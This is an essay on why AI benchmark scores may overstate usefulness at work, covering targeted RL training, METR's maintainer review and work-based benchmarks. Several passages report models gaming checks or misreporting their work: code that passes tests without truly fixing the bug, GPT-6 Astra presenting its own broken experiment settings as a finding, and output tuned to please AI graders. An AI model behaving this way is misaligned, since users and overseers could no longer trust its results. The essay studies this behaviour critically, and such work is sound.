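With *t* at 0.2, more targeted training wouldn't improve other work much either. The evaluation score can rise only 40 points from its starting level of 60%, so even a perfect score would add just eight points to other work.

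Most jobs contain some tasks that resemble an evaluation and some that don't. If a share *s* of a job resembles the evaluation, the average gain across the job is 20 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *t*) points.

| Share of the job that resembles the evaluation | Average gain if *t* = 0.2 | Average gain if *t* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 points | 16 points |
| A quarter | 8 points | 17 points |
| Three quarters | 16 points | 19 points |
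| All | 20 points | 20 points |

Poor generalisation matters most when the evaluation is very different from the job. In a real model, *t* would vary between tasks, since practice at fixing Python bugs presumably helps more with Java than with tax returns.

Experiments have tried to measure this carry-over, and people who sell training tasks also have views on it. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who heads the RL environments product at the data company Scale AI, says that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there are fundamental limitations. The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Both may be right, but their businesses do better if *t* is low, because developers then have to buy separate environments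 for each kind of work.

### What developers buy

RL environments have become a sizeable business. Rane said in February 2026 that more than half of Scale AI's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers.

Many of the products are copies of familiar software. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better PowerPoint slides. A vendor builds an imitation of PowerPoint and hires consultants or designers to write the criteria for grading the slides.

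Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex programming task can cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so vendors also sell the same environments to several developers.

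The computing used to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize, one of the environment companies, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task. If each task is priced at $1,000, 10,000 tasks would cost $10 million to buy and another $24 million to train on.

Total spending is harder to estimate. The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but no public account shows what the company actually spent. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers buy roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data from American vendors, but according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), this covers data work in general, with no separate figure for environments.

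Even $1 billion would be small next to the cost of computing. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly said the bottleneck was quality control. It is hard to supervise a growing number of contractors, and a model learns very little from a buggy copy of a website.

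Programming is still a major source of demand, but demand for office work is growing quickly. One founder expected it to "explode" in 2026 and explained that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This is about the closest the interviews come to a rule for choosing environments, and it only partly fits Sutskever's account. Developers that look for quantifiable tasks will tend to choose the kinds that also make good evaluations, which fits his account, but looking for valuable tasks means thinking about customers.

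### What is documented and what is inferred

Many training tasks look like evaluation tasks. Prime Intellect has offered to pay for environments based on prominent benchmarks. Barber and Denain's interviewees described programming environments whose graders use the same kinds of tests as SWE-bench Verified, although one founder said newer environments were starting to include the issue trackers and code editors that programmers use at work.

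Training tasks can resemble an evaluation without anyone having aimed at it, because both often come from the same raw material. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, was built automatically from the history of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its creators started with about 450,000 proposed code changes. They kept those that programmers had accepted and that came with tests, then checked that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks.

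Kourabi and Patel expect the large developers to use a similar process. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Anyone who builds tasks this way will get something very close to SWE-bench Verified, even if they chose the method only because it is the cheapest way to make many programming tasks that a program can grade.

The claim that developers choose training environments to raise their scores rests on testimony. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that he had lost trust in benchmarks. He argued that a program can check nearly every benchmark, so developers can easily train for it, and their teams "inevitably construct environments adjacent" to the benchmarks. Ross Taylor, who worked on language models at Meta, said in Interconnects' mid-2025 *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state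 of AI* that the headline numbers developers publish on release day are mostly worthless. He put more trust in the unusual home-made tests that users post the next day, since most developers have probably not optimised for them, and the most trust in a week or two of ordinary use.

Sutskever, Karpathy and Taylor have all worked at large developers, so their agreement is some evidence for this view. But they were describing a general habit, and none of them identified a specific environment that a company had added to raise its score on a specific evaluation.

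The large developers do not appear to have published their training mixes or their reasons for choosing them. Barber and Denain report that some developers build environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities confidential. The closest to an official account is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He writes that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later methods, including RL, are "targeted elicitation" of what is already there, but he doesn't explain how OpenAI chooses its targets.

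Pachocki's view differs from Sutskever's but is compatible with it. If RL mainly draws out abilities that pretraining has created, a rise in scores could reflect broad ability that the model already had. But a developer could draw out an ability on tasks that resemble evaluations and leave it unused elsewhere.

### Scores that rose without better pretraining

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show how much of the past rise in scores came after pretraining. The usual measure of pretraining is loss, or how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. RL doesn't affect it, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Kaplan's article, lists the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal version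 of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measure loss on different text and that the capability scores came from different test set-ups. The difference in text doesn't affect comparisons between one company's models, and the difference in set-ups seems unlikely to account for 22 points.

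These gains came from the part of development in which people choose the tasks, as Sutskever's argument requires, but that doesn't make them narrow. OpenAI's o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer, which could help with much ordinary work. The capability score combines many evaluations, so it can't distinguish a broadly better model from one trained for the tests.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is a little more suggestive. It finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but its evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A smaller speedup on those tasks would fit Sutskever's account, but it would also fit the simpler idea that RL works best where grading is easy.

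The argument is probably weaker for 2026 than when Sutskever made it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from improvements made after pretraining, but that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year and that groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Better pretraining should help with many kinds of work, and open problems have no answer key to train towards. Some of the rise in scores in 2026 therefore probably has little to do with targeted training.

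### Is targeting harmful?

Aiming training at an evaluation does little harm if the evaluation closely resembles the work. In the last row of the table of gains, where the whole job resembles the evaluation, the customer gets all 20 points whatever the value of *t*. For example, a model trained and tested on filing expense reports is useful to anyone who needs them filed.

The growth of training environments for office work makes this reply stronger than it was in 2025. Evaluations have moved in the same direction. Kourabi and Patel cite GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts compare the model's work with a human professional's. But the grading also has to match employers' standards. If an automatic grader accepts an expense report that an employer would reject, training on such reports may raise the model's score without saving anyone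 time.

Another reply is that developers can train on a wider range of tasks. Patel suggested to Sutskever that if winning programming competitions doesn't give a model good judgement about a real codebase, developers could add environments that reward that judgement, and others for building different kinds of application.

The toy model shows why this might work and why a developer might hesitate. Suppose a job consists of four kinds of task in equal amounts, only one of which resembles the evaluation, and *t* is 0.2. Narrow training adds 20 points on that kind and four on each of the others, for an average of eight. Now suppose the developer spreads the same effort equally over all four. The first tasks of any kind usually teach the most, so assume a quarter of the effort produces half the direct gain, or ten points. Each kind also gains two points from practice on each of the other three,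 for a total of 16.

The gain across the job has doubled, but the evaluation score is now 76% instead of 80%. A company whose rival has just announced 80% may not like that tradeoff. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Taylor for Interconnects, thought Anthropic had made a similar one with Claude 4 in 2025. He called the release "lame" on paper but said it delivered for users, and he considered this a bold choice for a company constantly raising money from investors.

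Instead of adding more environments, Patel also suggested finding a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else. This would directly raise *t* in the toy model. Sutskever thinks it can be done, because people do it, but he declined to discuss how. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel took developers' spending on teaching models individual office skills as a hint that they expect poor generalisation to continue. He acknowledged that they might also have a more ordinary reason, which is that teaching the model Excel once is cheaper if millions of customers use it.

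That reasoning works less well for a procedure that only one firm uses, because a vendor can't sell the environment to anyone else. Some large companies pay start-ups to train a model on the companies' own tasks. OpenAI offers a similar service, but as of January 2026 Kourabi and Patel believed it was unstable and too expensive for most customers.

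## The view that benchmarks leave out much of the job

In a rival explanation to Sutskever's, benchmark scores are accurate, but people read too much into them because benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work and cover only part of it. For example, a firm whose procedures are unlike anyone else's would struggle to learn much from the scores, because no benchmark contains its work. This would be true even if no developer had ever chosen a training task with an evaluation in mind.

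### What a benchmark task lacks

Each task in SWE-bench Verified starts with a written bug report and ends when the tests run. A programmer at a company may first have to find out from a customer what went wrong, ask a colleague why the code is written that way, and decide whether the bug is worth fixing this month. Once the fix is written, a reviewer may ask for another version.

Benchmarks built to resemble office work have many of the same omissions. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* All three give the model one fixed set of instructions and grade its output, so it can't clarify the goal or respond to comments. The tasks also aren't connected to a company's wider policies or strategy, and their creators removed confidential and personal data, which may leave the files simpler than real ones.

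Benchmarks also leave out the colleagues who must use the result. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. Forty percent said that in the past month they had received low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo.

Some of these omissions make models look worse than they are. An employee who misunderstands a request usually finds out from the first reply and tries again. A test that allows only one attempt rules this out, so it may understate what a model could do with ordinary supervision. The view holds only if the omissions that raise scores matter more than the ones that lower them, and the best evidence on this concerns the human reviewer.

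### When maintainers review code that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests would also pass human review. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a public software project. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a tool for running tests). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and models pass about the same share of those 95 as of the full set.

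The maintainers reviewed 296 changes from five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that the tests had done so on only one of 27 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the changes that human programmers had originally made to fix the same bugs. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

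The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' own automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook the absence of new tests, which a project would normally require, and this favored the models.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had originally adopted all of them. METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate to expect for any good set of changes in this review, and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. If the same model passes the automatic tests on 70% of the tasks, the adjustment narrows the gap between its test score and its acceptance rate from 36 points to 20. The test score stays at 70%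 because the human changes all pass the tests.

After adjusting for noise in maintainers' decisions, the models' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below their automatic score. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. METR concludes that even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The adjustment is based on only 47 human changes, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would still be large at either end of that range, at about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

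The maintainers' strictness does not seem to explain all of the gap between their judgments and the automatic scores. They also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and they put the average human change at about 90%, so many of the human changes they sent back needed only finishing touches. Even when METR counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the models' success rate was only about half their automatic score.

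Some changes were rejected for poor code quality because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, some broke other parts of the software, and some passed the tests for the reported bug without properly fixing it.

Claude Opus 4 did little better with the maintainers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its attempts passed the tests and fell short only on quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. A buyer who looked only at the automatic score would have missed these differences and seen Opus 4 as a bigger advance than the maintainers did.

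METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a change after the maintainer objected. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may be out of date.

The study also provides little evidence on whether the gap is growing. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but that difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone the gap narrowed.

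### Code that needs another half hour

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, was an earlier and smaller study that used harder tasks and a stricter standard. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in METR's first developer trial. The tasks had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The code changes people wrote averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

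The agent passed the human programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and found that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the programmers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. The later study partly excused these faults, which helps to explain why its acceptance rate was so much higher.

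METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four attempts that had passed, and 42 minutes to fix a typical attempt, whether or not it had passed. The tasks took people 78 minutes on average, so these figures, taken at face value, imply that code nobody would merge could still save 36 minutes on a typical task, less the time needed to write the request and read the result.

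That is hard to reconcile with METR's trial on the same projects, in which AI slowed developers down. The estimates of fixing time are probably too low. METR's reviewers made them by comparing the agent's code with a finished human solution, which a developer doing the task for the first time wouldn't have. The reviewers were also not the original developers, and METR calls the estimates very rough. Both projects are large and have unusually high standards, so the same code might have been good enough for a small internal tool.

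Neither study clearly separates this explanation from Sutskever's. METR suggests that RL with verifiable rewards may make models better at whatever a program can check, in which case documentation and readability would lag because developers trained models less on them. A reviewer who rejects a badly documented change can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or just wasn't asked for documentation, which would be much easier to fix.

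### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR's time horizon tries to put scores into a unit that means something at work. METR has skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and records how long they take. (Some of the longest tasks have only estimated times.) It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success:

*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

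Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon at 50% success, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Because *h* and *β* determine the whole curve, the horizon for 80% success isn't a separate measurement. Improvement on very long tasks can flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon.

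In January 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This means the model is expected to complete about half of the tasks that would take a person that long. The figure is not the time a model can work alone, as people often assume, and models usually finish the tasks much faster than a person would.

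The usual criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained and well defined, and none requires knowledge of an existing codebase or several rounds of discussion with a person. A messier task might have a vague goal or depend on files that someone else is still changing. In its article, METR accepts that its tasks differ from real work in these ways and warns against concluding that a firm can hand every task shorter than the horizon to a model.

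How much the criticism matters depends on whether mess only shortens the horizon or also slows its growth. METR finds that the horizon has doubled every six to seven months over the long run. If mess cuts the horizon to an eighth of its measured length, but the horizon for messy work doubles just as fast, messy work is three doublings behind, a delay of 18 to 21 months. If mess also slows the doubling, the gap grows every year and the measured horizon becomes a steadily worse guide to how well models handle messy work.

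METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. Even if horizons for these tasks double at the same rate as for software tasks, that constant gap puts them about two and a half to four years behind.

Converting horizons into time saved is harder still. METR points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a firm can automate. A better model may need help half as often, but its failures will tend to be more complicated and take a person longer to resolve.

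### Benchmarks built from paid work

Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from the kinds of work people are paid to do. Brand and Burnham compared three of them in February 2026.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 480 from investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
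| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | Experts, who compare the model's work with a professional's | Experts, who compare the model's work with a professional's | An AI model with a list of criteria |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

In one GDPval task, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and must prepare a quote for a possible client. It receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's on 60% of GDPval tasks and called it a tie on another 14%, which together make up its 74% score.

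GDPval gives the model exactly what it needs for each task. APEX-Agents is messier, with duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. For example, a model asked whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law has to find the right documents among papers about a different client and non-European laws.

Messy files could explain the difference between 74% and 30%, especially as the APEX-Agents tasks take people less time, but there are other possible causes. Language models were also used to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and the models being tested had to manage 79 specialised tools, which Brand and Burnham suspect held them back. A comparison that kept the task and the judge the same and changed only the files would be much better evidence.

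### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has the strongest claim to realism because its tasks are projects that clients paid for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, 358 freelancers supplied the 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

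A project counts as automated if human judges consider the model's work at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. By mid-2026, the rates were 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

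Better models explain only part of that rise. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. If every attempt had used the full $150, each successful project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. Most attempts were meant to finish below the limit, so the actual cost was lower, but a client would also have had to identify the 16% of results that were successful.

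The index's results are also a problem for the time horizon. The Center for AI Safety found that METR's method fitted them poorly, because models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, yet they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. How long part of a job takes a person therefore doesn't reliably predict whether AI can do it.

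The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The center tuned the agent to match human decisions on older models, then used it on two new ones. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the model from different angles, which is the sort of computer use that AI agents are worst at. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing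 them.

### What a high score would mean

Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as it improves on all three benchmarks, but they don't think even very high scores would mean that it could do whole jobs. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, handing them to AI and checking the results, much as programmers already do with coding agents.

If tasks like those in a benchmark take up a share *p* of a worker's week, and AI cuts the time they need to a fraction *c* of what it was, the week's work takes 1 − *p* + *pc* of the original time. Output per hour is then 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *pc*) times as high.

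If such tasks fill 40% of the week and checking the AI's work takes a quarter of the time the tasks used to take, the whole week's work takes 70% as long, so output per hour rises by 43%. Even a perfect AI that needed no checking would raise it by only 67%, because the other 60% of the week would be unchanged. For a worker who spends only a tenth of the week on such tasks, the limit is 11%.

The share *p* varies widely between occupations, so it matters which ones a benchmark covers. OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. This leaves out most of what a nurse or an electrician does.

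Others have deliberately made their benchmarks less representative. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields and the best models are too expensive for many tasks. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That is a reasonable way to track the most advanced models. But if Kan and colleagues are right about where the value lies, there is also reason to expect national productivity to lag, because most people work in fields where the best models are not yet worth their cost.

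Agents' Last Exam, one of the benchmarks they criticise, tests multi-step professional assignments. In November 2026, according to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher on it than Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points higher than its own predecessor. The scores include partial credit, so it is hard to tell from them how much of the work is usable.

Suppose a client will accept a report only if it meets ten requirements, and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. The model would average 65% in partial credit, but only about 1% of its reports would be acceptable. That share would rise to 60% if the model met each requirement 95% of the time, and to 90% if it met each one 99% of the time. Real faults tend to occur together, so the contrast would be less extreme. Even so, partial credit scores could rise for years with little effect on anyone's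 work before models became useful quite suddenly.

### Testing AI on a firm's own work

Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

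*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It capped their answers at so short a length that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Testing whether the program ran would not have caught this, and a manager who didn't check the settings might have believed the finding. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much.

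The result was the same with newer models. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

Of the evidence so far, this test probably comes closest to an actual job, and it supports the view that ordinary benchmarks miss much of what a job involves. But it was small and covered one unusual organisation, whose staff wrote the criteria for their own work. The comparison with a new employee is also a little unfair to the models, since a new employee who was unsure about the length limit could have asked someone.

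### When models catch up with the better benchmarks

If benchmarks mislead mainly because they leave out much of the job, models should score lower on more realistic tests, and progress on those tests should lead to progress at work. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index and on Epoch AI's tasks fit the first prediction. But poor generalisation could also explain them, because a model that had learned mainly from tidy tasks would do badly on untidy ones.

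The second prediction is more useful, and one of Epoch AI's tasks supports it on a very small scale. The test originally included making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped the task and now partly automates that step in its daily work. For that task, the gap between the model's score and its economic effect closed almost as soon as the model met the standard.

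Dropping the chart also lowered Fable 5.1's average score, because it removed a task the model could usually do. Benchmark designers often leave out what models can already do. METR says it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. OpenAI now uses an internal GDPval v2 with longer projects. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which happens to equal the best result on the original OSWorld at the end of 2025. The newest benchmark will nearly always show models falling short, even as they become able to do more work, so a persistent shortfall is weak evidence that AI isn't becoming more useful.

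The view can also become too easy to defend. When models do well on GDPval but national productivity hardly rises, its supporters can reply that GDPval leaves out messy files. If models then master messy files, supporters can say that it leaves out meetings. The view is worth testing only if its supporters name the missing part in advance and predict what will happen once models can handle it.

Benchmarks probably leave out vague instructions, and the evidence on how well models handle them is mixed. Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives about forthcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. The model did a lot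 of sensible work from a very loose request, but it is not yet clear whether customers will pay for the newsletter. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user had in mind.

Human review is a better candidate, because METR has already measured how much it lowers the score. Developers could respond by training models on realistic tasks with realistic standards. METR expects them to, since anything a program can grade can also become an RL environment. It says this makes it hard for outsiders to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate real performance. For work like the bathroom project, though, the Center for AI Safety's experience suggests that an AI judge would reward the fake picture. A developer would have to pay people to inspect the files, which would be slow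 and expensive enough to make large-scale training difficult.

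## The view that models lack reliability and cannot learn on the job

Users as well as developers have to check a model's work. If users can't predict its mistakes and it never learns from their corrections, the model may save them little time even if it scores well on realistic tasks.

Unreliability and an inability to learn are different weaknesses. A pocket calculator is extremely reliable but never learns, while a good trainee makes many mistakes at first and fewer over time. Dwarkesh Patel's argument is mainly about the inability to learn.

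### Why Patel still hired an editor

Patel set out his case in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to build language-model tools to tidy his transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short, text-only tasks that should suit a language model. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. The models did not improve in this way, and he still paid a person to rewrite the transcripts.

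He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played the instrument either. Students would not learn to play this way, even if the notes improved.

A model's weights normally stop changing once its developer releases it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a chatbot's answer, for example, doesn't change them. Developers could keep adjusting the weights, but new training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. People forget more gradually. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly while the neocortex changes slowly.

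Models do adapt within a session. When Patel rejected a model's paragraph and showed it his own version, its suggestions for the next paragraph could be good, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned about his style.

Patel and Sutskever both argue that models also need far more examples than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). That is at least 50,000 times the person's total, though the count leaves out everything else a child sees and hears. The difference matters at work because a new employee can often act on a single correction, while Patel says developers need examples and grading criteria from at least hundreds of experts for each skill they build into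 a model.

### The macrophage and the dilemma

In his December 2025 essay, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

Patel accepts that a model could learn the task, but objects that the lab would need a training pipeline for its own way of preparing slides, then another for the next small task, and so on. A new colleague might learn the task in an afternoon. Suppose, for illustration, that collecting labelled slides and training a model takes 40 hours of staff time, and the task takes ten minutes a week. Even if the model never made a mistake, the lab would need more than four and a half years to recover the time.

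Developers can't turn some work into training tasks. RL works best when a model can attempt the same task many times. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel points out that a thousand agents can each try to add a missing feature to their own copy of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can pay to build an imitation of the site, but nobody can replay a court case or the founding of a business, and the outcome of either may take years.

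These examples lead to a dilemma about developers' spending on RL environments. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in teaching them to use Excel beforehand. If they won't, human-like AI is not close.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Patel acknowledges the saving from teaching a common skill once, and a developer can earn money from that skill before a model that learns better makes the training obsolete, even if that happens in two years. Patel replies that most jobs also require a lot of company-specific knowledge. That is a fair point, but the training is still useful even if it doesn't cover everything a job requires.

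A third possibility is that skills built in through RL let AI automate AI research, and the automated researchers then discover how to make models learn like people. Patel called this "super implausible" in December 2025, because a system without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century.

Patel (2026) has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He was struck by how quickly models had learned to solve well-defined mathematics problems, and he thinks AI research resembles that kind of mathematics because researchers can measure whether a new method works.

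Patel (2026) still thinks that models' poor learning explains much of the lag. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He has changed his estimate of how soon this weakness will go away. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

AI companies' revenue counts against this view. Patel expected them to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on learning, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already well on the way there by July 2026. Customers will evidently pay a great deal for models that don't learn as employees do, although they might pay far more for ones that did.

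### Notes, long context and memory

A model whose weights don't change can still use new information in its context, which is all the text it can take into account at once, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that if a few paragraphs of Patel's writing are enough to teach a model his style, Patel could put a file of good examples into the context at the start of every session.

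Patel had a less encouraging experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which compresses a long session into a summary when the context fills up. Claude Code often undid an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz had the same problem. He suggests explaining the reason in a code comment, as programmers do for each other, though he did not yet know whether this worked. He also thinks Patel's 100 hours are small next to what employers and schools invest in a person, since many employees take years to become profitable.

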